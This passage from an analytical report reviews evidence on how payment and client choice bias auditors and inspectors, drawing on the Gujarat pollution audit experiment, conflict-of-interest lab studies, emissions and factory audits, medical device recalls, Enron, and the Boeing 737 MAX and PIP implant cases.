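Duflo and colleagues also doubted that some of the elements would work alone. If auditors got a higher fee but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money or hand some of it back to the plant. If the colleges checked readings but plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business. And an auditor assigned at random for a fee of 24,000 rupees couldn't afford to take all the measurements. In the earlier calculation, random assignment lowers the chance that an auditor loses a client by being honest, and re-measurement raises the chance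 that a false pass is discovered. The experiment changed both, so it doesn't show that random assignment would be enough without the checks.

The evidence on the separate parts of the reform is weaker. Reported pollution in the reformed group drifted down during the first year, probably because the plants were getting cleaner, then rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system when accuracy pay began. This suggests that auditors became more honest. But the researchers introduced accuracy pay for everyone in the reformed group at the same time. The auditors had also just seen how accurate their first-year readings were, and the researchers had randomly reassigned auditors to plants, so either could have contributed. Audit firms also seem to have reported more accurately at plants under the old system after the colleges checked one of their clients in that group, presumably because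 the firms realised they could be checked again.

A regulator that wants similar results should therefore adopt all of the reforms together. People usually remember the random assignment, which is easy to do (Duflo and colleagues note that the regulator could use Microsoft Excel), but nobody has shown that it works by itself.

### Experts who lean towards whoever hired them

Many of the Gujarat auditors must have known they were making up numbers, so laboratory experiments are better evidence of how a conflict of interest affects people who are trying to be accurate.

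Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, describe three such experiments. The first appears to be the study of big-firm auditors that the press reported in 2002. The researchers gave 139 auditors five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company in question had hired them, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor. Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

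The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations, smaller than the news coverage suggested, and only just statistically significant (p = 0.037). It also doesn't show who was biased, since the investor's auditors may have been too strict. But the auditors had unusual reasons to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had just collapsed, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". A real client offering a real fee would probably have had more influence.

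The researchers also varied whether the auditors worked out their own answer before or after seeing the company's. This made no significant difference, so having auditors form their own view first may not do much to reduce bias.

The second experiment tested whether people can put their bias aside when they have a reason to. The researchers recruited 112 members of the public, in groups of four, to play the buyer and seller of a company and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information. The agents first reported to the buyer or seller they represented. They then gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value, and earned a $3 bonus if it was within $3 million of the figure from a panel of experts. The panel's figure was $14 million, but the sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents $9.8 million.

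The agents knew they might be biased but underestimated by how much. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their estimates averaged $4.2 million below the experts'. In the third experiment, with another 112 people, 57% of agents bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were.

The way agents were paid had no statistically significant effect on their private estimates. Some got a flat $9, some earned more if their principal got a better price, and some could receive extra money afterwards if the principal was pleased with them. Even the flat-fee agents were biased. But the experiment had only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The third experiment used a flat fee throughout and varied how well agents knew their principals.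 Agents who never met their principals seemed somewhat less biased, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

Money seems to have mattered much more in Gujarat than in this experiment, probably because a Gujarat auditor who wanted to be accurate could take the sample and send it to a laboratory. The agents had nothing to measure. They could only think harder about evidence they had already read from one side's point of view, and a bonus doesn't help much with that. The experiment also probably exaggerates how partisan a typical auditor would become, because agents, unlike auditors, are supposed to take sides.

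Evidence from the courts suggests that professional experts also favour the side that hires them. In real trials it is hard to tell whether a fee changed an expert's opinion, because lawyers look for experts who are likely to agree with them (Association for Psychological Science, *Predicting Sexual Crime*). To avoid this problem, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. The experts scored each offender's risk on two well-established scales. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. With a difference that large, a prosecution expert would give a higher score than a defence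 expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

The participants were experienced and used structured scales, which exist partly to limit personal judgement. After the study, the researchers sent them their scores so they could compare themselves with the others, but many still didn't think the problem applied to them, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*.

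Like a lawyer, a manufacturer that hires an auditor can choose someone sympathetic, who may then lean further towards it. Random assignment prevents that choice, but the auditor may still come to favour the manufacturer. The agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments took sides even though their principals had not picked them for their views. An assigned auditor probably also needs to feel that it works for the regulator or the public, which is one reason to pay it from a central pool.

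### When auditors disclose the conflict

A certificate could state that the manufacturer paid for it, so that readers trust it a little less. This is much easier than changing who hires the auditor, but Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. In their experiment, people estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers. The estimators earned more for being accurate, but some advisers earned more when the estimate was high. When the researchers disclosed this conflict to the estimators, the advisers exaggerated more, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough.

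Disclosure can leave people worse off, as in this invented example. Suppose a jar holds $15. Without disclosure, the adviser suggests $18 and the estimator believes it, which is $3 too high. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $24. The estimator, now suspicious, takes off $4 and guesses $20, which is $5 too high.

Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives two reasons why advisers exaggerate more. They try to make up for the fact that they expect listeners to discount what they say, and they feel less guilty because listeners have been warned. Listeners find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. In one study that Cain describes, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the result as a year, and then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. The phone numbers strongly influenced their guesses, despite being obviously irrelevant.

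Later studies support part of this. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both of the advisers' motives in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). A direct replication using house prices again found that advisers gave more biased advice when they disclosed a conflict. But neither the replication nor the original study found a clear effect on the people receiving the advice, so the evidence that disclosure makes advice worse is stronger than the evidence that it harms recipients. Other experiments have found that disclosure makes advisers less biased in some settings.

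In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that many of the favourable experiments are unrealistic because they make it too obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A hospital reading a pump's certificate has no such clue, and the auditor may sincerely believe the report.

Disclosure might do more good by discouraging conflicts. Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* that advisers who would have to disclose a conflict tended to avoid having one. An auditor could likewise turn down consulting work from a client, but under the client-pays model it can't turn down the audit fee, so the main conflict would remain.

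Competition is another possible remedy. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a version of the coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. That makes sense when the client relies on the advice. In a safety audit, the manufacturer is the client but other people rely on the result, so competition can reward leniency, as it did in Gujarat.

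### Judgements that nobody can measure again

The Gujarat results are encouraging. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, says in its summary *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* that it is reasonable to assume adapted versions of the reform would work similarly in other audit markets. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries. Their caution seems right, because the reform relied on several features of pollution audits that many safety audits lack.

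The most important feature of the experiment was that someone else could repeat the auditor's measurement. Checking a fifth of the readings cost only about $180 per plant per year. A regulator could similarly check the flow rate of an infusion pump by buying a few pumps and testing them in another laboratory. It is harder to check an auditor's conclusion that the pump's designers considered every serious way its software could fail. A second expert who disagrees may have found a mistake or may just have a different opinion, so the regulator has no correct answer against which to score the auditor. Paying auditors for agreeing with the second expert would give them a reason to guess what that expert was likely to think, and to leave out an unusual worry that might be right.

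Such judgements also leave the most room for bias, so the part of the reform that would help most with complex designs is the hardest to apply to them.

Random assignment also needs enough auditors who can replace one another. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered than the researchers could use, and each could do the job in three one-day visits. An auditor of aircraft software or an advanced AI system may need months to understand it. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when learning about a client takes a lot of work. That would save effort but also give the auditor and the client more time to become friendly.

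The Gujarat market may also have been unusually bad, with prices below the cost of an honest audit. Where auditors already do most of the work properly, there are fewer false passes to remove. Duflo and colleagues suspect that even in Gujarat, audits of the largest plants are more reliable, because a different class of auditors does them, mostly non-profit institutions with reputations to protect. The experiment also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, plants or auditors might find ways to win over the people who re-measure.

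Testing the auditor may partly substitute for re-measurement. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which the person in charge secretly changes something to see whether the monitor reports it. For example, a shop owner might slip an extra $20 into the till to see whether the cashier reports a surplus. They thought this impractical for pollution because the regulator would have to ask factories to pollute more. It could be easier with software. A regulator could plant known faults in a test copy of the pump's code, give it to the auditor and count how many the auditor finds and reports. That would expose an auditor who wasn't looking or who kept quiet, but it would be a poor test of the auditor's ability to find dangers the regulator hadn't thought of.

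## Statistical studies of inspections, certificates and consulting fees

The Gujarat experiment covered one kind of audit in one Indian state. Records of ordinary inspections cover far more, from car tests to company accounts. Researchers usually can't repeat the inspector's measurements, so they check whether results vary with things that shouldn't affect an honest inspector, such as who pays the bill or how many competitors are nearby.

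### Emissions tests in New York

New York State leaves vehicle emissions tests to private garages and fixes the price. When Bennett, Pierce and colleagues wrote *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), a test cost about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages could attract drivers by passing more cars, but not by charging less.

Bennett and colleagues obtained 28 million tests that 11,423 facilities carried out between 2007 and 2010, and counted the other facilities within 0.2 miles of each one, or about two city blocks. Each extra neighbour was associated with a pass rate 0.07 percentage points higher, or about 0.09 points after they adjusted for the car's make, model, age and mileage, the neighbourhood and the year. Because only 7% of cars failed, this is equivalent to roughly one failing car in a hundred passing instead. The first neighbour seemed to matter about three times as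 much as the average one.

A garage could earn much more from a driver's servicing and repairs than from the test fee. Owners of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee spent an estimated $2,200 a year on servicing and repairs, and about half of such spending is gross margin for the garage. Failing a car to get the repair work could lose the garage business, because drivers could take a failed car elsewhere, and those whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year.

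Comparisons suggest that leniency explains the higher pass rates. Some facilities, such as those of police departments and universities, tested only their own vehicles and had no customers to lose. Their pass rates didn't rise with the number of competing facilities nearby. Pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners shop around less, didn't either.

The rules also made it easier to cheat on older cars. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer before a test, but this also resets indicators that show whether the computer has had time to check for faults. The test allowed two unset indicators on cars from 2000 or earlier and only one on newer cars. Each additional competitor was associated with a rise of 0.25 percentage points in the pass rate for older cars and almost no rise for newer ones.

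The study did not directly observe garages cheating or retest the cars. Older cars also fail more often, which gives a lenient garage more failures to hide and may explain part of the difference. Competition can account for only a little of the cheating. Earlier studies of tailpipe tests, an older method, estimated that garages in California, Mexico and New York fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed.

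Each nearby rival raised new garages' pass rate by about 0.29 percentage points, compared with 0.07 for established garages. With no rivals nearby, however, new garages were about one percentage point stricter than established ones. A regulator that opens safety auditing to new firms should therefore watch them closely, especially where there are already many auditors.

### Factory audits for global brands

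Clothing and electronics brands commonly hire auditors to check their suppliers' factories for child labour, unpaid wages and fire hazards. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, weeks after auditors had certified that it met a respected standard for working conditions. Locked emergency exits and barred windows, which the standard forbade, trapped some of them.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. It compared audits of the same factory at different times, so lasting differences between factories, such as size or industry, can't explain the results. The average audit found 6.5 violations.

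| Circumstance | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained team member had taken one more course | 0.14 more violations |
| The team was all women, compared with all men | 6% more |
| The team was mixed, compared with all men | 7% more |
| The audit was unannounced | 0.2 more violations, not statistically significant |

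The 8% difference is much smaller than the effect of the Gujarat reform, probably because the factories had less influence over their auditors. The same company did the audits whoever paid, and the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. The figure therefore mostly measures the effect of paying an auditor, not of choosing one. A factory that could also choose its auditor would probably get a more lenient report.

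Training mattered about as much as payment. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses found about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. Teams found 0.6 fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit. The courses taught practical skills such as spotting a falsified payroll, while postgraduate degrees had no clear effect. Auditors evidently can miss problems through ignorance as well as leniency, and courses are easier to arrange than a new payment system.

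The study's main weakness is that nobody knows how many violations each factory had. A returning auditor may find fewer violations because the factory fixed the problems from the last visit, although Short and colleagues adjusted for the number of earlier audits. A blocked fire exit also counts the same as a poorly stocked first-aid box, so a team that reports more violations may not be better at finding the deadly ones.

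Familiarity seems to affect government inspectors too, even though the companies they inspect don't pay them. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?*, a trade-press article, describes a study of inspections of medical device makers by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The risk of a recall was 57% higher after an investigator's third audit of the same company. This supports rotating inspectors regardless of who pays them.

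In the factory data, a factory's second audit found on average 0.9 fewer violations than its first, the third 2.2 fewer and the fourth 2.8 fewer. Some of this decline is probably real improvement, but factories may also have learned what to hide. Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016), in *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics*, found several conditions under which codes of conduct and monitoring were more likely to go with better labour standards.

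Stronger evidence that inspections can improve safety comes from California, where the state workplace regulator randomly chose some high-hazard workplaces for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared them with similar workplaces that the regulator could have chosen but didn't. Injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost by 26%. The injury counts came from workers' compensation claims, so a lenient inspector couldn't have produced the result by overlooking problems. But unlike private auditors, who can only write reports, these government inspectors could impose fines.

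### Recalls of medical devices in Europe and the United States

In Europe, the maker of a new heart valve chooses and pays a notified body to assess it, while in the United States the FDA reviews such high-risk devices itself. If private assessors are more lenient, devices that reach the European market first might have more safety problems.

In *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) studied 309 heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that entered the European market between 2005 and 2010. They found safety alerts or recalls for 27% of the 232 devices approved first in Europe and 14% of the 77 approved first in the United States. After adjusting for time, device type, company size and other factors, they found that the rate was 2.9 times as high for the Europe-first devices (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

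The difference is large, but private assessment may not be the cause, because the two systems also required different evidence. The United States generally required proof that a high-risk device was effective, while European rules at the time required proof that it was safe and performed as its maker intended. A notified body could have applied those rules perfectly and still passed devices that the FDA would have rejected. The Europe-first group also included 103 devices that the United States had not approved, though the analysis adjusted for this.

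Recalls are hard to interpret. A newer study, *Market of First Launch for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Kadakia, Lalani and colleagues, 2024), examined 230 devices that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023. Manufacturers later recalled 31.5% of those first launched abroad and 19.6% of those first launched in the United States. This gap resembles the earlier pattern, but lenient foreign assessors can't fully explain it, because the FDA had approved all the devices before any recalls. The devices first launched abroad were also more often implants. With only 46 devices in the US-first group, a gap this size could arise by chance (a simple test gives p of about 0.11).

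Recall rates depend heavily on how dangerous a product is to begin with. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, found that devices on the FDA's strictest review route had 2.7 times the recall risk of those on the easier route, 510(k) clearance. The FDA uses the strict route for the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, so the review itself presumably isn't what makes them dangerous.

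A comparison within the United States avoids the differences between the two legal systems. Since the late 1990s, makers of some lower-risk devices have been able to send their 510(k) applications to private reviewers, who make a recommendation to the FDA. Maisel (2011), in *510(k) Premarket Notification Analysis of FDA Recall Data*, found that private reviewers had handled 9.9% of the clearances later affected by a recall, but only 7.3% of the others. The odds of a recall were about 40% higher after a private review. Private reviewers can't take life-sustaining devices or permanent implants, which makes the result more worrying. But Maisel didn't adjust for device type. Radiology equipment, for example, was over-represented among recalls, which could explain the gap if private reviewers handled a lot of it. Manufacturing errors caused 29% of recalls, and a reviewer who reads an application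 has little chance of preventing those.

The programme's later history suggests that the quality of private reviews was a problem. Miller, Blanks and Yagi (2023), in *The 510(k) Third Party Review Program*, report that the FDA often had to repeat the reviewers' work, and that use of the programme fell from a peak of 9.3% in 2008 to 2.4% in 2020. In 2021 the FDA withdrew one reviewer's accreditation because it had misrepresented who did and signed its final reviews. Miller and colleagues still want to expand the programme, with better training and more reliable demand, because it could free scarce FDA staff to study complicated devices. That is a good reason to use private reviewers for simple products, provided the FDA keeps enough staff to check their work.

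Europe's approach can also get useful devices to patients earlier, a benefit that recall figures don't measure. Among the devices in Hwang and colleagues' study that needed a new high-risk approval in the United States, the median delay between European and US approval was three years. But Hwang told TCTMD, in *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, that European doctors seemed to make little use of new devices until clinical trial results came out, so fewer patients may benefit from early approval than the delay suggests.

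A more direct test would compare notified bodies to see whether those that pass more devices also have more recalls, but the data are hard to get. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review, describes a request to the makers of 192 recalled devices for information that included which body had approved them, which only four provided. In *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*, a notified body says in an e-mail that it works on behalf of the manufacturer and that the clinical data are commercially sensitive.

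A low recall rate can also result from weak surveillance. Suppose that two countries each have 100 dangerous devices on sale. If the first finds and recalls 30 of them and the second only 10, the first country's approval system will look worse because its surveillance is better.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

An auditor can also have fees for non-audit services at stake, as Arthur Andersen did when it audited Enron. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and about $27 million for consulting, tax advice and help with share offerings.

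In February 2001, Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an internal e-mail, they considered Enron's aggressive accounting and the possibility that its fees could reach $100 million a year. They kept the client. Carl Bass, an in-house expert at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. In March, after Enron complained, Andersen stopped him from advising on the audit. In November Enron corrected its accounts, cutting nearly $600 million from several years of profits, and in December it filed for bankruptcy.

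Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue but a much larger share of the revenue of its Houston office, where the partners in charge of the audit worked. The case is good evidence that a client's future value can affect how an audit firm treats an internal critic. It is weaker evidence against consulting, because Andersen might have tried just as hard to protect a $52 million fee for auditing alone. We also can't infer from one scandal how often auditors who sell consulting do honest work.

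### Three tests of consulting fees

Larger studies became possible in 2001, when American listed companies had to start disclosing what they paid their auditors for auditing and for other services. Three well-known studies used different signs of a bad audit and reached different conclusions.

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, compared fee disclosures from about 3,000 companies with signs that the companies were manipulating their profits. Companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit services were more likely to report profits that just met or slightly beat analysts' forecasts, and to have unusually large discretionary accruals. Accruals are the part of reported profit that doesn't match cash received or paid during the year, such as a sale the customer hasn't paid for yet. Researchers predict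 a normal level from factors such as sales and equipment, and treat the rest as discretionary, meaning that managers may have chosen it.

But unusual accruals are not necessarily dishonest. A fast-growing company may have many sales that customers haven't paid for yet and also need a lot of consulting. In *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) showed that the results depended on how researchers measured accruals and fees. After adjusting for companies' financial performance, they found no systematic evidence that consulting had compromised auditors.

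In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam examined whether auditors of companies in financial distress had warned that the companies might not survive. They found no significant link between these warnings and non-audit fees, and suggested that auditors' fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed the fees.

This is a useful test because clients strongly want to avoid such a warning. But it has the same weakness as Reynolds and Francis's study of these warnings, because a bankruptcy soon exposes a lenient auditor. An auditor could so be strict about whether a client will survive and still be lenient about how the client values its stock.

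*Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) compared companies that restated, or corrected, their published accounts for 1995 to 2000 with similar companies that did not. It separated the fees paid to auditors by type of service. The study found no significant link between restatements and fees for designing financial information systems or for internal audit work, both of which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted. Companies that paid more for unspecified other services had more restatements, and those that paid more for tax services had fewer.

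The studies therefore disagree partly because they measured different things. Frankel and colleagues used a common but ambiguous sign of poor accounting, DeFond and colleagues used a clear but rare decision, and Kinney and colleagues used mistakes that had been found and corrected. If tax work helps an audit and some other work harms it, a study that adds all the fees together may find either effect or neither, depending on which services the companies bought.

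Companies also choose how much consulting to buy from their auditors. A badly run company may need more help and also have worse accounts, which would make consulting look harmful even if it had no effect. But a company that expects scrutiny may buy its consulting elsewhere, while one with nothing to hide keeps using its auditor, which would make consulting look safer than it is. Statistical adjustments help only if researchers can measure these differences.

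Studies that count restatements miss errors that are never discovered. Suppose that 12 in 100 companies that buy consulting from their auditors have serious errors in their accounts, and that a third of these errors are discovered. Among 100 companies that don't buy consulting, 10 have serious errors and 40% are discovered. Both groups would have four restatements, even though the consulting clients had more errors. If consulting makes auditors less willing to expose errors, restatement counts could understate the harm it causes.

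### Whether consulting can improve an audit

The main argument for letting auditors sell other services is that doing this work teaches them things about the client that help with the audit. Economists call this knowledge spillover. For example, an accountant who prepares a company's tax return may notice an error in its accounts. The tax result in Kinney and colleagues' study fits this explanation, but another possible explanation is that well-run companies are more likely to buy tax advice from their auditors.

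*A Review of Archival Auditing Research* (DeFond and Zhang, 2014) covered the later research and reported that most studies had found little evidence that non-audit services make audits worse, although investors often seemed to think they do. It also covered evidence that what auditors learn from non-audit work, particularly tax services, can improve their audits. The fear that consulting usually corrupts financial audits therefore has weak support, at least under the rules and penalties that listed companies' auditors face.

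Many of these studies used the fees a client had already paid, but DeAngelo's theory concerns profits the auditor still hopes to earn. In *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality*, Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014) found signs that audits before the Sarbanes-Oxley restrictions were worse where the auditor had the chance to sell the client more services later. A client that buys no consulting this year may still influence an auditor who hopes to sell it some next year.

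Consulting may also harm audits by taking up managers' time and attention, even if it biases no one. Beardsley, Imdieke and Omer (2021), in *The Distraction Effect of Non-Audit Services on Audit Quality*, found lower audit quality at offices that put more emphasis on non-audit work. Ending an office's consulting for one audit client wouldn't solve this problem if the office then sold the consulting to others.

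The evidence against combining auditing with other services is stronger outside finance. *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, Short and Toffel's review of research on financial auditors, regulatory inspectors and factory auditors, lists the chance to sell other services among the conditions that make monitors more lenient. The New York garages are an example, since repairs were worth far more to them than the test fee. Investors can sue an accounting firm that approves false accounts, but people who breathe polluted air are unlikely to find out which garage passed the car.

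Knowledge gained from consulting could still help with a safety audit. An auditor that had helped design an infusion pump's alarm would know the alarm's weak points better than an outsider, but would have to criticise its own work to report them. The manufacturer can get most of the benefit without the conflict of interest by having its design consultants explain those weak points to a separate auditor.

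## What accident inquiries found about auditors and their clients

After a disaster, inquiries and courts can demand e-mails and drafts, which sometimes show what an auditor knew when it signed off, something statistical studies rarely reveal. Four well-documented cases involve an aircraft, a breast implant, a dam and the outer walls of a tower block.

| Case | Who checked | Who paid the checker | What the checker approved |
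|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX, 346 deaths in 2018 and 2019 | Boeing engineers acting for the regulator | Boeing | Safety analyses of the flight controls |
| PIP breast implants, withdrawn in 2010 | TÜV Rheinland, a notified body | PIP | The maker's quality system and design file |
| Brumadinho dam, 270 deaths in 2019 | TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary | Vale, the mine's owner | The dam's stability |
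| Grenfell Tower, 72 deaths in 2017 | Three British testing and certification bodies | Makers of cladding and insulation | Claims about how the products behave in a fire |

### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. In both, a faulty sensor set off flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is a detailed public account based on about 600,000 pages of records.

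The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that tilts the plane up or down. The plane had two sensors that measured the angle at which the wing met the air, but MCAS used only one, so a single failure could set it off.

In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the plane handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing let MCAS work at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. Hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and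 the committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew.

Boeing's own staff did most of the checking. About 1,500 of them, called authorised representatives, judged on the FAA's behalf whether Boeing's designs met the regulations, while Boeing paid and supervised them. An FAA office of about 45 people, only about half of them engineers, oversaw their work. The FAA's policy was to keep new and safety-critical items for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

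At first the FAA kept responsibility for approving the two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted Boeing's analysis of the stabiliser and delegated the approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the latest version of the other analysis, which needed corrections, and delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. It certified the plane in March. The FAA had picked the right documents to check, but gave up control of them in the last few months before certification, when a delay would presumably have cost Boeing the most.

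Some of the representatives knew about problems that the FAA did not. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013, a representative agreed to a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing employees had written that calling it new might bring more certification work and pilot training.

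Others raised the right questions, but only inside Boeing. In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The next year a Boeing employee wrongly assured a colleague that MCAS would shut down immediately if the sensor was faulty. No rule required representatives to pass such concerns to the FAA, and Boeing's procedures put managers between them and the FAA's engineers. Under an older system, the engineers who acted for the FAA had dealt regularly with a contact at the agency.

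In November 2016, Boeing surveyed its representatives about pressure from the company. More than 520 answered, and 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, 80% of them more than once. Of all respondents, 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, later told the committee that 97% understood how to make a report. Both findings can be true, since people who know how to report pressure may still be afraid to do it.

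Boeing says it told the FAA about MCAS repeatedly and by name, and described it as new. The House committee accepted that Boeing disclosed the software but concluded that the company played it down. After the first crash, FAA staff drafted a review that found Boeing had complied with the regulations. An international team of aviation authorities concluded that separate groups at the FAA had received fragmented information about MCAS. The team thought the agency would probably have spotted the danger if its engineers had known the details.

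The FAA also had failings that had nothing to do with who paid the representatives, which suggests that a regulator can become too accommodating even when the manufacturer doesn't choose it. FAA managers sometimes overruled their specialists and sided with Boeing, for example over lightning protection on the 787. When the FAA surveyed its safety staff in 2019 and 2020, 56% of respondents from the certification service thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, though only a quarter of all safety staff took part.

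### What changed at Boeing after the crashes

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including information about systems that move the flight controls without the pilot's input. The FAA must approve each new representative and provide advisers whom representatives can contact directly, and it can impose fines for interfering with representatives. The provision that most directly addresses the ten-second problem requires the FAA to check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical or unusual features.

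The law left the basic arrangement in place, so Boeing still employs the people who check much of its design work. In 2021 the FAA wrote to Boeing that some of these representatives had described conflicts of interest and difficulty being open with the agency (Stars and Stripes, 2021). But Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues* reports that the agency had surveyed only 32 of about 1,400 representatives, so the survey can't show how common these problems were.

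Boeing's own surveys suggest slow improvement. In 2019, 44% of representatives reported undue pressure and 37% were concerned about retaliation, according to The Spokesman-Review. In a later survey, 49% said that interference by managers had eased, 45% saw no change and 6% thought it had got worse. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* reports that about 24% of the representatives, who act for the regulator, still feared retaliation and so were uneasy about reporting bad news.

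Penalties for pressuring representatives have been small for a company of Boeing's size. In 2020 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $1.25 million over undue pressure and interference at the South Carolina plant that builds the 787 (Werfelman, 2020, *FAA Says Boeing Pressured Agency Designees*).

The new law seems to have slowed the approval of new designs. The FAA certified the smallest MAX, the MAX 7, only in August 2026. AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026) attributes much of the delay to the law's requirements. The largest, the MAX 10, followed in October after thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026).

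Boeing has also regained the delegated authority to issue airworthiness certificates. Each new plane needs one to confirm that it is safe to fly and matches the approved design. The FAA took over issuing them for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks, and in July 2026 the FAA returned the work to Boeing because both were reaching similar findings (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). Alternating weeks is a sensible way to test a delegated inspector, though Boeing's staff knew the FAA was watching. These checks couldn't have prevented the crashes, because the fault in MCAS was part of the approved design.

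In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA. A jury acquitted its former chief technical pilot in 2022. Prosecutors later said Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, but they then reached a new one with the company, and a federal judge dismissed the case against the company at their request in November 2025.

### PIP's implants and TÜV Rheinland

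Boeing's representatives worked inside the company and could see its test results. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body separate from TÜV SÜD, saw far less of its client, the French breast implant manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP sold implants to several hundred thousand women. It filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel specified in its design file.

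PIP, a French maker of silicone breast implants, chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, which examined the design file and audited the quality system, the procedures and records a factory uses to control what it makes. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. It didn't test the silicone or look through PIP's business records. Before the visits, PIP's staff hid the evidence of fraud. French government inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted ordering staff to deceive the auditors, and in 2013 a French court sentenced him to four years in prison for fraud.

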